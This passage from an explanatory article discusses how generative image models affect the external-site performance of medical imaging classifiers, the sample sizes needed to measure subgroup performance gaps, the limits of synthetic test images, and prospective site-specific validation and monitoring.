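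They attribute the success of Ktena and colleagues to outside information, including unlabeled images from the destination. That explanation fits the skin photographs but not the X-rays, where the generator trained only on CheXpert and external AUC still rose by 5.2%. RoentGen-v2 was pretrained on web images but fine-tuned only on X-rays from Boston, and its benefit was larger at every external site than in Boston. Apparently, more stable training or less reliance on quirks of the home hospital can improve performance considerably at other sites. Neither result guarantees an improvement at another hospital, and the wider AUROC gap in Spain shows why each site should be checked separately.

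Kulynych and colleagues suggest that hundreds of test cases may be enough where training would take thousands. To measure a gap between subgroups, each group needs hundreds of cases from ill patients. Suppose a classifier finds about 80% of melanomas in both of two groups. Measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points takes about 490 confirmed melanomas per group. If 2% of the photographed lesions are melanomas, finding that many requires labeling roughly 25,000 lesions from each group.

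Generated patients can't replace real patients from a new hospital. Ibrahim and colleagues used CompDiff images to test a classifier on rare groups and found that this reduced the error in estimating its performance. Such tests could help with sampling error at a hospital whose images the generator has learned. They can't show how the classifier will perform with an unfamiliar scanner or a different form of the disease at another hospital, because the generated images won't reflect either.

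All of these studies used archived data, and none measured what happened to patients after doctors began using a classifier. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the sites where a developer expects to use the classifier, then running it there without letting it influence care. Doctors could compare its predictions with the eventual diagnoses in each patient group, and the developer could retrain it for that site if necessary. Monitoring would continue after doctors started to rely on it, since patients and equipment change. Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment.
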